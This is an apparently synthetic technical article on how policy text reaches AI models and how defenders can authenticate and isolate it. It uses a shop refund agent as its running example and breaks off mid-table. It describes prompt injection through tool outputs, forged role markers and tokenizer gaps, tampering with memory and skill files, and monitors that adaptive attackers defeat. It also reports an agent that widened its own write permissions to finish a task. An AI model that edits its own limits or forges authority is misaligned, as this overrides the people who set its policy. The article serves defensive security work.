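# Authenticating and isolating the policy text given to AI models at inference

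## How policy text reaches a model, and where it can be replaced

Policy text is the set of written rules that an operator gives an AI model as input each time the model runs. Examples include the system prompt of a bank's chatbot, a safety specification that a developer places before every conversation, and the moderation rules that a platform gives to a safety classifier, a model that judges whether content breaks a policy. Unlike the dispositions that training leaves in a model's weights, these rules are text that the operator can rewrite in a minute, and the new version governs the next conversation. Anyone else who can rewrite the text, or get the model to act on other text in its place, has the same power. Replacing the policy in either way is policy substitution, which requires no access to the model itself.

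Some defences isolate the policy by helping the model distinguish it from the rest of the input and give it priority. Others authenticate it by using ordinary software to check, before the model receives the text, who approved it and whether anyone has altered it. Which kind helps depends on where someone tampers with the text on its way to the model.

Suppose a shop runs a refund agent, a language model that reads customers' messages, looks up orders and calls a payment tool. Its policy text contains the sentence "Refunds above $200 need approval from a member of staff." If a customer asks for $450 back on a broken coffee machine, the agent's choice to pay at once or pass the case to a person depends on whether that sentence reaches the model intact and what other text arrives with it.

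### From storage to output

The sentence is first stored as text in a file or a database row, usually alongside other text the agent will load. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) lists what current agents load: a built-in system prompt, which users typically cannot modify; memory files, which the agent loads into every new session; skills, which are short instruction files whose full text enters the input only when the agent invokes them; and definitions of sub-agents, each of which becomes the system prompt of a helper that starts with its own fresh input. The refund agent might keep its limit in the system prompt, notes on past disputes in a memory file, and instructions for warranty returns in a skill. The obvious way to tamper is to change $200 to $2,000 in the system prompt, but adding a line about a "new limit" to the memory file could work nearly as well. In February 2026, an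 attacking AI agent gained write access to 95 system prompts of McKinsey's internal platform Lilli, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

The harness then has to fetch the text. This is the ordinary program around a model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and stores its files. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, uses "harness" for the whole runtime around the model, including the part that determines what enters the input, when, and in what form. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its system prompt from six components: persona, memory, tool guidance, facts about the environment, behavioural rules and skills. The refund limit would be one of the behavioural rules. Like the other components, these typically come from configuration files.

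Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives a first-hand account of one such program, the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness reads its main instructions from a file named in the user's configuration, or uses instructions bundled with the software if the configuration names none. An attacker can therefore edit either the file or the setting that points to it. Editing the setting leaves the original rule unaltered on disk, but the harness no longer reads it. The harness then sends its request to a server, which lays out the final prompt, so if a shop rents its model, the server's operator handles the rule after the shop does. According to Bolin, the server writes the system message and sets the order of the opening items, while the client supplies the tool definitions and the instructions.

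Each message carries a role, a label the harness uses to mark the message's source. Harmony, the format OpenAI documents for its open-weight gpt-oss models, has five roles, in descending order of authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer message contains what most people call the system prompt. So the refund rule arrives as developer text, the customer's complaint as user text and the order record as tool text. Because a role applies to the whole message, if the shop's programmers paste the customer's delivery note into the developer message, the note gets the same authority as the policy.

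A chat template, a set of formatting rules that comes with the model, turns the list of messages into one continuous text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence, and that formats vary. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they share a base model. Someone could also tamper with the template, which writes text into every input. An altered template could add a sentence to every conversation without changing the shop's policy file.

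A tokenizer converts the text to tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. Some tokens are reserved, meaning that only the harness can insert them and no ordinary text converts into them. Harmony uses 200006 for the start of a message, 200008 for the boundary between its header and content, and 200007 for its end. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that if a customer types the characters of the start marker, they become several ordinary tokens instead of 200006.

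The model's final input is a single row of integers. These encode, in order, a start marker, the word for the developer role, the refund rule, an end marker, another start marker, the word for the user role, the complaint, and so on through the order record. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, writes the row as S‖M‖T, for system prompt, memory records and tool outputs joined end to end.

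The models that Edelman and colleagues tested identify a passage's role by its markers, but also by its writing style and by text that resembles the markers. The real markers are enough in principle, since a model could look back to the last reserved token and read the role word after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a two-layer transformer could do this. They built tool-use tasks in five settings, including bank accounts and email, and put a passage that imitated a user's message into a tool's output. Every model carried out the imitated request more than 95% of the time except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time. In AgentDojo, a public test environment for such attacks, six models followed imitated requests between 63% and 104% as often as they followed the same requests from the real user.

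These tests let the attacker insert any characters, including ones that some real tools would filter out. The attacker also imitated a user, who ranks below the shop's policy. But if staff approve refunds by typing into the conversation, an imitated approval still satisfies the shop's genuine rule.

The sequence of tokens also grows during a conversation. When the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result and sends everything again, so each new Codex prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the list of messages with a shorter one. A refund limit that arrived in one of the original messages might then remain only in a summary, unless the harness inserts the original text again.

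In the last step, the model emits a tool call, such as a refund of $450, and the harness executes it. The written rule can affect the call only by influencing which tokens the model generates. A program that compared the amount with the rule's $200 threshold before the refund was issued would be a reference monitor, which is a check outside the model that every relevant action must pass and that the model cannot alter.

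### Five adversaries

An adversary can reach different points on this path depending on what they can write. In the first row below, "untrusted content" means text in the model's input written by someone without the authority to set policy.

| Adversary | Can write | Cannot write | Likely move against the refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of untrusted content | Emails, reviews, web pages and order notes that the agent will read | The stored policy, the harness, the role labels | Imitate a rule or an approval |
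| Agent editing its own files | Whatever its tools can write, often including memory and configuration | Files outside the reach of its tools | Raise the limit to finish a task |
| Intruder in the storage system | Policy rows, memory files, older versions | Signing keys, if the shop keeps them elsewhere | Change the limit or restore an old one |
| Employee with edit rights | The policy, through the normal editing process | Other people's approvals, if the process demands them | Save a new limit under a valid login |
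| Operator | Everything on the path that the model's provider does not control | The provider's system message, and the weights of a rented model | Run a different policy from the published one |

Researchers already define attackers this way. The attacker in Leong's study can write memory records or influence tool outputs, but holds no cryptographic keys and cannot alter the system prompt or the software outside the model. An ordinary customer of the shop can do roughly as much, since an agent that handles refunds has to read what customers write. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that something like an email inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to open and a source of hostile instructions.

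An agent may edit its own files without intending harm. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) report that a user asked an agent to create a file in the home directory. The agent had no permission to write there, so it added the directory to its own list of writable locations and created the file. In their tests, a frontier model with no protection saved a change to one of its own limits on 25 of 72 ordinary requests. Hossain and Mahmud call this compliance rather than initiative, since the change was the shortest way to do what the user wanted. Similarly, if a shop manager told a refund agent to stop bothering staff about every broken coffee machine, the agent could raise its own limit even though the manager hadn't asked it to.

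One adversary can also gain the access of another. The outsider who wrote a skill that the shop installs has no access to the shop's storage, but the skill may run with the agent's permissions and write to the instruction files that the agent loads at startup. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the agent then has no way to tell whether a user or a skill wrote an entry.

Employees can change the policy text directly. The AI company xAI said this happened to the prompt of its Grok chatbot in May 2025. The operator is an adversary only from the standpoint of others, such as a customer who has read that a person reviews large claims, or a regulator who has received a copy of the policy. Neither can see which text the shop's harness actually loads.

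### Six properties that can fail separately

Precedence concerns which text wins when two instructions conflict. OpenAI's account of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, gives each instruction an authority level for this purpose, OpenAI explains. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, make the idea exact. A context C is a time-ordered list of messages, each with a privilege level ℓ, and the levels run system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool. I(C) is the set of all instructions in the context, each with the level of the message it came from. The instructions that the model ought to follow form the active set A(C):

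A(C) = I(C) ∖ { i ∈ I(C) : some j ∈ I(C) has ℓ(j) ≻ ℓ(i) and conflicts with i }

An instruction drops out if it conflicts with one at a strictly higher level. The shop's rule is at the system level and the customer's demand for an immediate $450 is at the user level, so the demand drops out. But if an intruder adds "refunds up to $2,000 need no approval" to the same system prompt, that sentence has the same level as the shop's rule, and both stay in the active set. Precedence therefore can't stop this attack, however well the model applies it.

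Separation concerns which text is policy. This is hard to determine because the same message can be an instruction or data, depending on what the user wants done. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email in which the sender asks when a company will release its next model. The email is data if the user wants the agent to summarize the inbox, but it contains a request to act if the user wants the agent to reply to the messages.

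A model can have either precedence or separation without the other. The forged messages of Edelman and colleagues exploit the ranking of roles. A refund agent that always obeys the higher-ranking source will still pay out $450 if it mistakes an order note for an instruction from the shop, which is a failure of separation. Precedence fails if the agent correctly recognizes that a long, pleading message comes from the customer but gives in to it anyway.

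Integrity, authenticity, freshness and authorisation concern the policy text and its history, regardless of how the model interprets it. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US standards institute, defines integrity as the absence of unauthorised modification, including insertion, deletion and substitution, since the data was created, transmitted or stored. Authenticity concerns who approved the text. The nearest term in NIST's draft is source authentication, which verifies who created or sent information.

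The simplest tool for checking integrity is a hash, a short, fixed-length value computed from a text of any length. With a well-designed hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash, and changing a single bit of the text yields a completely different hash, according to NIST's glossary. If the shop records the hash of its policy on Monday and someone changes $200 to $2,000 before the shop computes it again on Friday, the two hashes will differ. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an intruder who can overwrite both the policy and the recorded hash can make them match.

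A message authentication code closes that gap with a secret key. The program that saves the policy computes a checksum from the text and the key, and the harness, which holds the same key, repeats the calculation before it uses the text. An intruder without the key cannot produce a matching checksum. But anyone who can check a code can also make one, so the code doesn't show which key holder approved the text. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* glossary entry therefore describes these codes as providing authenticity and integrity but not non-repudiation, the property that a signer cannot later deny having signed.

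A digital signature uses two keys. The head of finance signs the policy with a private key that nobody else holds, and the harness checks the signature with a public key that anyone may hold. An attacker who takes over the harness can read the public key but cannot use it to sign a new refund limit. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a properly implemented signature lets others verify origin, integrity and non-repudiation.

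A policy text can have integrity without authenticity, and it can have both without freshness, the property of being the version now in force. Suppose the intruder changed the limit on Sunday, before the shop recorded its first hash on Monday. Every later check succeeds because the text hasn't changed since Monday, but nobody with authority ever approved it. Integrity holds from the moment of recording, but authenticity fails. Now suppose the head of finance signed a policy with a $500 limit two years ago, and the intruder replaces the current file with that one. The signature is genuine and the text is unaltered, but it is out of date, so freshness fails. Presenting a genuine but outdated or already used signed text as current is called a replay. Neither a hash nor a signature reveals a replay unless the signed text includes something like a version number and the harness compares it with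 the latest.

Authorisation concerns whether the person who made a change had permission to make it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish it from authentication, which they call necessary but insufficient, because knowing who sent a request does not establish that the sender may have it carried out. For example, an employee of the shop might sign a new limit of $2,000 with a valid key, although company rules reserve any change above $500 for the finance department. The text is authentic, intact and current, but the employee did not have permission to change it. Conversely, if finance agrees to a limit of $300 and a clerk types it into the database without a signature, the change has permission but the harness cannot verify this.

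Leong measured the same split in experiments. A checker outside the model rejected all 750 of the forged, tampered, replayed or unsigned memory records it examined. Because the checks are deterministic, this result shows that the code works but doesn't estimate how well a determined attacker would do. Leong then tested instructions from a sender with a valid token, which gave the checker no reason to reject them. In 31 of 42 trials, the agent deleted files that the token covered but that the agent should have left alone.

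A policy that passes all these checks still goes through the template and the tokenizer. The harness verifies the signature before it assembles the input, and the model then receives the refund rule as ordinary tokens in the same sequence as the order note. Leong observes that a model cannot establish from the content of a memory record whether a claim of authority inside it is genuine. The shop can therefore deliver a signed, unaltered and current limit of $200, approved by the right department, and still lose $450 because of a sentence a customer typed into a delivery form.

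## Training models to rank instructions by their source

Suppose a shop sets a $200 refund limit and a customer insists on an immediate $450 refund. The limit holds only if the model puts the shop's instructions above the customer's. AI developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from higher-ranked roles prevail when instructions conflict. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2024, ranking system messages above users and users above tool outputs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, that version used GPT-3.5 Turbo and relied on language models to judge the results. OpenAI has since placed developer messages between system and user messages.

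The rule from Kariyappa and Suh in the previous section needs a total order on the privilege levels, meaning that any two can be compared, and strikes out single instructions. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, work with sets of responses instead. Let B₀ be every response the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the i-th role, counting down from the top. Then, for each role in turn:

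Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains at least one response

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The shop's rule excludes every response that pays out more than $200 without approval. The model should reply in Spanish if the customer asks, because many responses satisfy both the rule and that request. It should ignore a demand for an immediate $450 payment, because no response satisfies both. Read literally, the formula would also discard the request for Spanish if it came in the same message as the payment demand, because it tests all of a role's instructions together. Kariyappa and Suh's version would discard only the payment demand, which is presumably the intended result.

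Neither formula settles a conflict between two instructions at the same level. For such conflicts, Guo and colleagues tell a monitoring model that the later instruction supersedes the earlier one.

### How a model learns the ranking

IH-Challenge is a training dataset that OpenAI released in March 2026. Guo and colleagues used it to fine-tune GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes the kinds that score well more likely.

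A language model writes a skeleton for each task in advance, containing a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that grades the answer. The model also writes some answers that should pass and some that should fail, and the researchers keep the task only if the program grades them all correctly. They then review the remaining tasks by hand.

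During training, a second model without safety guardrails, the attacker, fills the slot. It proposes a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it based on the grader's result, until it stops or uses up a fixed number of tries. The model in training then answers the final message several times, the Python program scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. The attacker's weights never change, but its messages get harder over time because the model it is attacking improves. Guo and colleagues also mix in some ordinary writing and tool-use tasks so that the model doesn't lose other abilities.

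Guo and colleagues designed the dataset around three difficulties. One is that a wrong answer doesn't show why the model got it wrong. Suppose the system message asks for exactly 1,000 words, the user asks for something short, and the model writes 940 words. It may have followed the user's instruction, or it may have miscounted. They therefore chose instructions that are easy to follow when nothing conflicts with them, such as including the word "kiwi" or answering in valid JSON. The instructions also have to stay easy under attack, since an attacker could otherwise succeed by turning a small counting task into one with thousands of words.

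Conflicts between instructions can also be nuanced, and a language model that grades the responses makes mistakes that the model in training can learn to exploit. In one IH-Challenge example, the system message required a lowercase label, a developer message asked for a capital letter, and the model correctly answered in lowercase, but the judging model ruled that the attack had succeeded. A Python program that checks the letters doesn't make that mistake, but relying on such programs limits the dataset to tasks they can grade, which excludes most of the safety questions that operators care about.

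The remaining difficulty is that a model can score well on robustness by refusing too often. For example, a model that declines every message containing the word "password" will never leak one. Some of the tasks penalise this by presenting harmless requests that the attacker has reworded to look forbidden and counting a refusal as a failure. A robustness score alone doesn't show this problem and can favour the worse model. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

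### What the training changed

Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness here is the share of cases in which the response satisfies the highest-ranking instruction despite a conflicting one below it. The benchmarks include new attacks on the training tasks, public datasets, OpenAI's internal tests and attacks by people. Some of the results were:

| Test | What the model has to do | Before | After |
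|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor Jailbreak (system against user) | Give a student hints without revealing the answer | 96% | 99% |
| TensorTrust (developer against user) | Resist attempts to override its instructions | 76% | 91% |
| System IFEval | Keep to checkable rules in the system message | 92% | 96% |
| Developer–user conflicts | Follow the developer in longer conversations | 83% | 95% |
| System–developer conflicts | Follow the system message in longer conversations | 86% | 86% |

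The last row matters for anyone who supplies policy at the system level and lets other companies write the developer message, because training made the model more resistant to users in these conversations but not to developers.

Guo and colleagues also wrote a safety specification for each category of disallowed content and put it in the system message. On difficult conversations modelled on real ChatGPT traffic, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little change in helpfulness. The training tasks had been about things like PINs and JSON, so this is good evidence that the model learned something general about following the higher-ranked text. Its score on OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in tool outputs rose from 44% to 100%. However, its win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, on typical chat questions fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for the style users prefer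 fell from 46% to 40%.

Fixed attacks make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models. Successful attackers usually shared a $510 bounty for each combination of model and task type. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, although they made more attempts against the trained version (an average of 52 per task, compared with 33). Using a second copy of the model to check each answer reduced the success rate to 7.1%. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished model, whose weights were frozen, and the attacker's success rate kept rising as it trained.

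Other groups have had similar results with smaller models. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained open-weight models to reason about which instruction takes precedence before answering. For 7,192 tasks with checkable answers, they had Claude rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the system message. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the conflict cases of IHEval, a public benchmark, from 46.5% to 63.5%. The newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 42.9% without reasoning, 71.1% with it, and 91.0% when the system message also told it to work out which instruction took precedence. Training added only 1.5 points to that last score. Much of a capable model's apparent lack of skill may therefore be a failure to reason about the conflict. Guo and colleagues object that the tasks in this dataset are hard to follow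 even without a conflict, and that its attacks are fixed.

### How models fare on independent tests

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested 32 configurations of models from several companies, running 2,688 scenarios five times each. In some scenarios, a user asks for something that the system message forbids, such as a banned word, topic or tool call. In others, a tool's output contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, for example in a product description that a retail agent looks up. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. It averaged 84.6% when the user conflicted with the system message and 69.6% when a tool's output conflicted with the user. Without the conflict, the models succeeded 96.6% and 98.3% of the time, respectively, so most of the failures came from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task. *Language Shapes Instruction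 Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also compares results with and without a conflicting instruction, using a benchmark of 78,894 cases in six languages.

A model can resist conflicting instructions from one source much better than from another. Grok 4.20 kept to the system message 92.7% of the time, but resisted instructions in tool outputs only 61.2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in tool outputs and scored 93.1% against users. The type of rule also matters. Models obeyed a blanket ban on tools only 53.2% of the time, but averaged 91.5% on rules that limited how they could use a permitted tool, like the shop's refund rule. The higher figure is encouraging, but a shop that wrongly refunded about one in twelve customers who pressed for a refund would still want another safeguard.

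Wording helped some models far more than others. Adding instructions to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% when users made those attempts. In the other track, a detailed warning about tool outputs raised Grok 4.20's compliance from 31.0% to 88.9%, but raised that of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite only from 31.6% to 35.2%. A developer can't tell from a model's starting score whether a stricter system prompt will fix the problem, so it has to test the combination of model and prompt it plans to use.

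To handle conflicting instructions, a model has to find the relevant ones, decide which prevails, and write a response that carries out the decision. Kariyappa and Suh studied which of these steps fails. They put zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a conflicting user message, and read the models' reasoning whenever the response was wrong. On rules about format and wording, the models generally failed more often as the number of exchanges grew. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's errors came mostly from choosing the wrong instruction when the two were close together, and increasingly from overlooking the system instruction when they were far apart. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety tasks, it had often reached the right decision in its reasoning but then broke the rule in its answer. In one example, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then wrote out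 its instructions as pseudocode with the code included.

In another experiment, the system message told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English and a later user message asked for French. Compliance with the system message fell from 61.7% after one intervening exchange to zero after eight. Yet when Kariyappa and Suh asked the same model whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it answered correctly almost every time. They used this ability to build a monitor in which the model drafts an answer, checks it against the higher-ranked instructions and rewrites it if they conflict. This cut failures on format and wording rules by 81–99% across three models and raised the median response time by 48%. A faster monitor that checks only the input raised the median response time by 17%. Against attacks that adapted to GPT-5.3's responses, the faster monitor reduced successes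 by 45% and the slower one by 30%, so neither reliably stops a determined attacker.

Four levels may also be too few. A shop might want finance to outrank customer support and support to outrank marketing, even though all three write in the same developer message. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attached a numbered privilege tag to each instruction and told the model that lower numbers take priority. Their 853 tasks have up to 12 levels, and a model passes a task only if it satisfies every instruction that should prevail. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7%. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two levels. The scoring is strict, and Zhang and colleagues put the highest attainable score at around 80%, so these figures aren't comparable with the compliance rates above.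 But the models were also unstable, which strict scoring doesn't explain. In a version of the coding tasks where higher numbers take priority, the researchers shifted the numbers by up to three without changing their order. This changed the outcome of at least 8% of tasks for five of six models.

OpenAI reports much higher scores for its newer models, at least on the conflicts it trains for. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows the score for resisting instructions planted in search results and function outputs rising from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), later additions to that card show that attacks through tools and outside content still succeeded more often than direct ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99%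 of direct attempts by users to override system or developer instructions, and 99.79% of attacks through third-party content, up from 96.23%.

These rates are averages per query, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 19% of the time, compared with 1% if the chance were 0.01%. Real attempts aren't independent, but success rates are still higher in tests that allow repeated attempts. On 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from its public competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is still a large improvement in a few months, and it would be a mistake to argue for other defences by assuming that models will always be bad at ranking instructions.

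### Why ranking cannot detect a replaced policy

Suppose a model follows the hierarchy perfectly. An intruder opens the shop's database and changes the limit in the system prompt from $200 to $2,000. The harness loads the new text, labels it as a developer message and sends it to the model with the customer's complaint. The model ranks the developer above the customer, as it should, and pays out $450, which is more than the original limit allowed.

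More training can't fix this. If the head of finance had really raised the limit to $2,000 that morning, the harness would have given the model the same input, including the labels. A model's output probabilities depend only on its weights and its input, so they would be identical in both cases. If the model refused to apply the intruder's limit, it would also refuse to apply the finance department's. The model never receives the information that separates the two cases, namely who changed the database and whether they were allowed to, so learning which label takes precedence doesn't help it determine whether the text under that label came from the right person.

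Guo and colleagues use a tie-break in which the later instruction prevails. If an intruder left the original rule in place and added a contrary sentence at the end of the system prompt, a model that applied the tie-break faithfully would follow the added sentence.

Better training may even make it more damaging when someone succeeds in replacing the policy text. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% because GPT-5-Mini learned to follow the specification in its system message more closely. Guo and colleagues didn't test a malicious specification, but the training rewards obedience to the highest-ranked text whatever it contains, so a model would probably follow a harmful refund policy more reliably too. The same applies to gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's hierarchy-trained safety classifier, if someone replaces the moderation policy it reads.

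*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how completely enforcement can depend on which text is labelled as privileged. Its method, which needs no training, takes two conflicting passages, one labelled as privileged, and measures how much each contributes to the model's choice of its first output token. If the unprivileged passage contributes more, the method scales up the internal vectors that carry the privileged passage and scales down those that carry the other. In one set of tests, this adjustment raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B followed the system message from 4.9% to 92.0%.

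Zeng and colleagues then used the method to counteract the models' bias towards impressive titles. They put both instructions in a user message, attributed one to a senior person and the other to a junior one, and boosted the junior person's. In one setting, the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B followed the senior person fell from 60.8% to 18.2%. Because the method strengthens whichever passage is chosen, an attacker who controlled that choice could use it to enforce their own text just as effectively.

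Researchers who build hierarchies generally state this assumption. Zhang and colleagues have a trusted party assign the privilege numbers, and leave attackers who tag their own instructions with a high privilege to future work. McCauley and colleagues discuss a system message that tells the agent to obey an authenticated permission checker. The checker's answer arrives as tool output but has authority because a higher-ranked source delegated it. A document merely presented as containing an authoritative decision doesn't have that authority, even if it arrives the same way. Ordinary software has to verify that the answer came from the checker before the text reaches the model, so that the agent can tell the two apart.

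Instruction hierarchies therefore protect mainly against people who write untrusted content, because their text usually arrives with a low-ranking label. The model still has to perceive that label correctly, and the forged user messages in the previous section succeeded because models often inferred the role from the writing instead. Once changed text is in the system prompt, the hierarchy offers no protection, whether the change was made by an intruder in the storage system, an agent that edits its own instructions or an employee with edit rights.

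### Limits that hold whatever the system prompt says

One reply is that a developer can train some limits into the weights, so that no system prompt can remove them. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec has a "root" level of authority above system messages. Such a limit has an advantage over written policy because no adversary in the shop example, including the shop itself, can edit the weights of a rented model. Even if an intruder rewrote the whole system prompt, the model should still refuse to help build a weapon.

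OpenAI trains its models to be careful with consequential actions, but also supplies a written policy with each request on when an agent must ask the user for confirmation. To measure the effect of the text, OpenAI ran its models in simulated workplaces with and without the policy. The runs without it show how careful training alone makes the models. The tests were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions.

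| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Most of Sol's protection against unauthorised transactions came from the policy text, and deleting it would have increased those transactions fivefold. Astra without the policy did slightly better than Sol with it. This strongly supports the reply, at least for accidental or malicious deletion. However, OpenAI didn't replace the policy with one that permitted unapproved purchases, and a model may be cautious by default when the system prompt doesn't mention such purchases but not when the prompt allows them.

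Limits trained into a model have to suit all of its customers. A developer can train a model never to help with weapons, or to ask before a risky purchase unless it has approval. It can't train in the shop's $200 limit, because another shop has a limit of $2,000 and this one may change its own next week. So if an intruder raises the limit to $2,000, no trained rule could forbid the model from following it. OpenAI also needs rules that can change. In the GPT-5.6 card, it gives the ability to update the confirmation policy quickly as one reason for supplying that policy as text.

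## Separating policy from other text with reserved tokens and embeddings

The refund agent can rank the shop's rule above a customer's demand only if it can identify which tokens came from the shop. Separation marks those tokens in a way that untrusted content cannot reproduce. Someone writing an order note can include any sentence, even a convincing copy of the refund policy, but should not be able to write the mark that identifies a sentence as policy.

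The simplest mark is a plain-text delimiter, such as a line in capital letters marking the start of the policy. It doesn't meet this definition, because a customer can type the same line. Models still respond strongly to such labels. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 adopted the content of a passage 95.6% of the time after the label "Instruction:", 72.4% with no label and 11.4% after "Example:". A shop can use such labels in its own prompt, but anyone who writes an order note can use them too.

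Reserved tokens are harder to imitate, because the harness can insert their numbers directly instead of converting them from text. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state exactly when they are unforgeable. Let C be the set of reserved tokens that the chat template uses, and let E(t) be the set of tokens that the encoder produces from a text t. Nobody can forge the marks if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker can write.

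This condition concerns only the conversion of text into tokens. It holds or fails regardless of what the model later does with them.

Another way to separate policy from data is to mark the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for its tokens as its first step. The harness labels each token as policy or data, and the model alters the numbers for one group. This marks every token in a passage, whereas a reserved token marks only the passage's boundary.

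### The same marker, typed and inserted

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini model. The marker that opens the assistant's turn, `<|assistant|>`, is a single token, 32001, but a customer can also type it as text. A setting called special-token parsing controls whether the tokenizer converts the typed marker into token 32001 or into ordinary text tokens.

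| Who wrote the marker | Special-token parsing | Tokens the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | On | 32001 |
| Customer | On | 32001 |
| Harness | Off | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |
| Customer | Off | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |

The customer's marker is identical to the shop's whether parsing is on or off for the whole prompt, and with parsing off the model also no longer receives its real marker. The harness therefore has to convert its own template with parsing on and the customer's text with parsing off, then join the results.

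Willison expected Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates to stop typed markers from becoming reserved tokens, but wanted confirmation. Yang and colleagues later audited 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers and found that all of them turned a typed marker into the reserved token by default, and 99.6% still did so through the template function. So a token is reserved only if the software that encodes the messages prevents typed text from producing it.

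Since August 2023, Hugging Face's software has had an option to turn parsing off. Yang and colleagues found that 56.6% of the tokenizers remained forgeable with the option on, because it covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Many configurations don't declare the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning as special. The problem affected 84.7% of the 59 Qwen tokenizers and none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct configurations, which 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models use. This matters for the refund agent because the order record, which contains the customer's note, arrives between tool-result markers.

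Yang and colleagues propose a fix called nameless tokenization. The software copies the tokenizer and, in the copy, empties the table that links marker spellings to reserved tokens. It then lays out the chat template with placeholders for the messages, replaces the template's own markers with their token numbers, and uses the copy to convert all the remaining text. Since the copy has no entry leading to a reserved token, no spelling can produce one. When the researchers tested 16,415 altered spellings, 27.3% produced a reserved token with no defence, 5.1% did with the usual option on, and none did with nameless tokenization.

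A filter that deletes markers from incoming text can also stop forgeries, but it damages text that needs to contain them, such as a log that a software company's support agent might have to read. Yang and colleagues asked five models to copy, identify, count or redact the markers in a block of text. Accuracy was 59.9% with nameless tokenization, 2.2% after a filter had deleted the markers, and 8.5% with no defence. On ordinary prompts without markers, nameless tokenization produced exactly the same tokens as the standard method, so it has almost no drawback for an operator.

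### How much a forged marker helps an attacker

Zhan and colleagues measured the effect of reserved tokens by placing forged role markers in a tool's output and changing only how the tokenizer encoded them. Their test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an attack succeeds if the agent calls a tool the attacker named. Encoding a marker as ordinary tokens also makes the prompt longer, so they ran a control that kept the reserved tokens and added the same number of tokens elsewhere. The added length changed attack success rates by at most 1.7 percentage points.

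The last column below shows the results after the attacker adapted by searching for other spellings of the markers. Those figures come from a separate set of cases, on which, without a defence, the attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate as in the first column.

| Model | Forged marker as reserved token | Same characters as ordinary tokens | Ordinary tokens, best spelling found |
|---|---|---|---|
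| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 92.2% |
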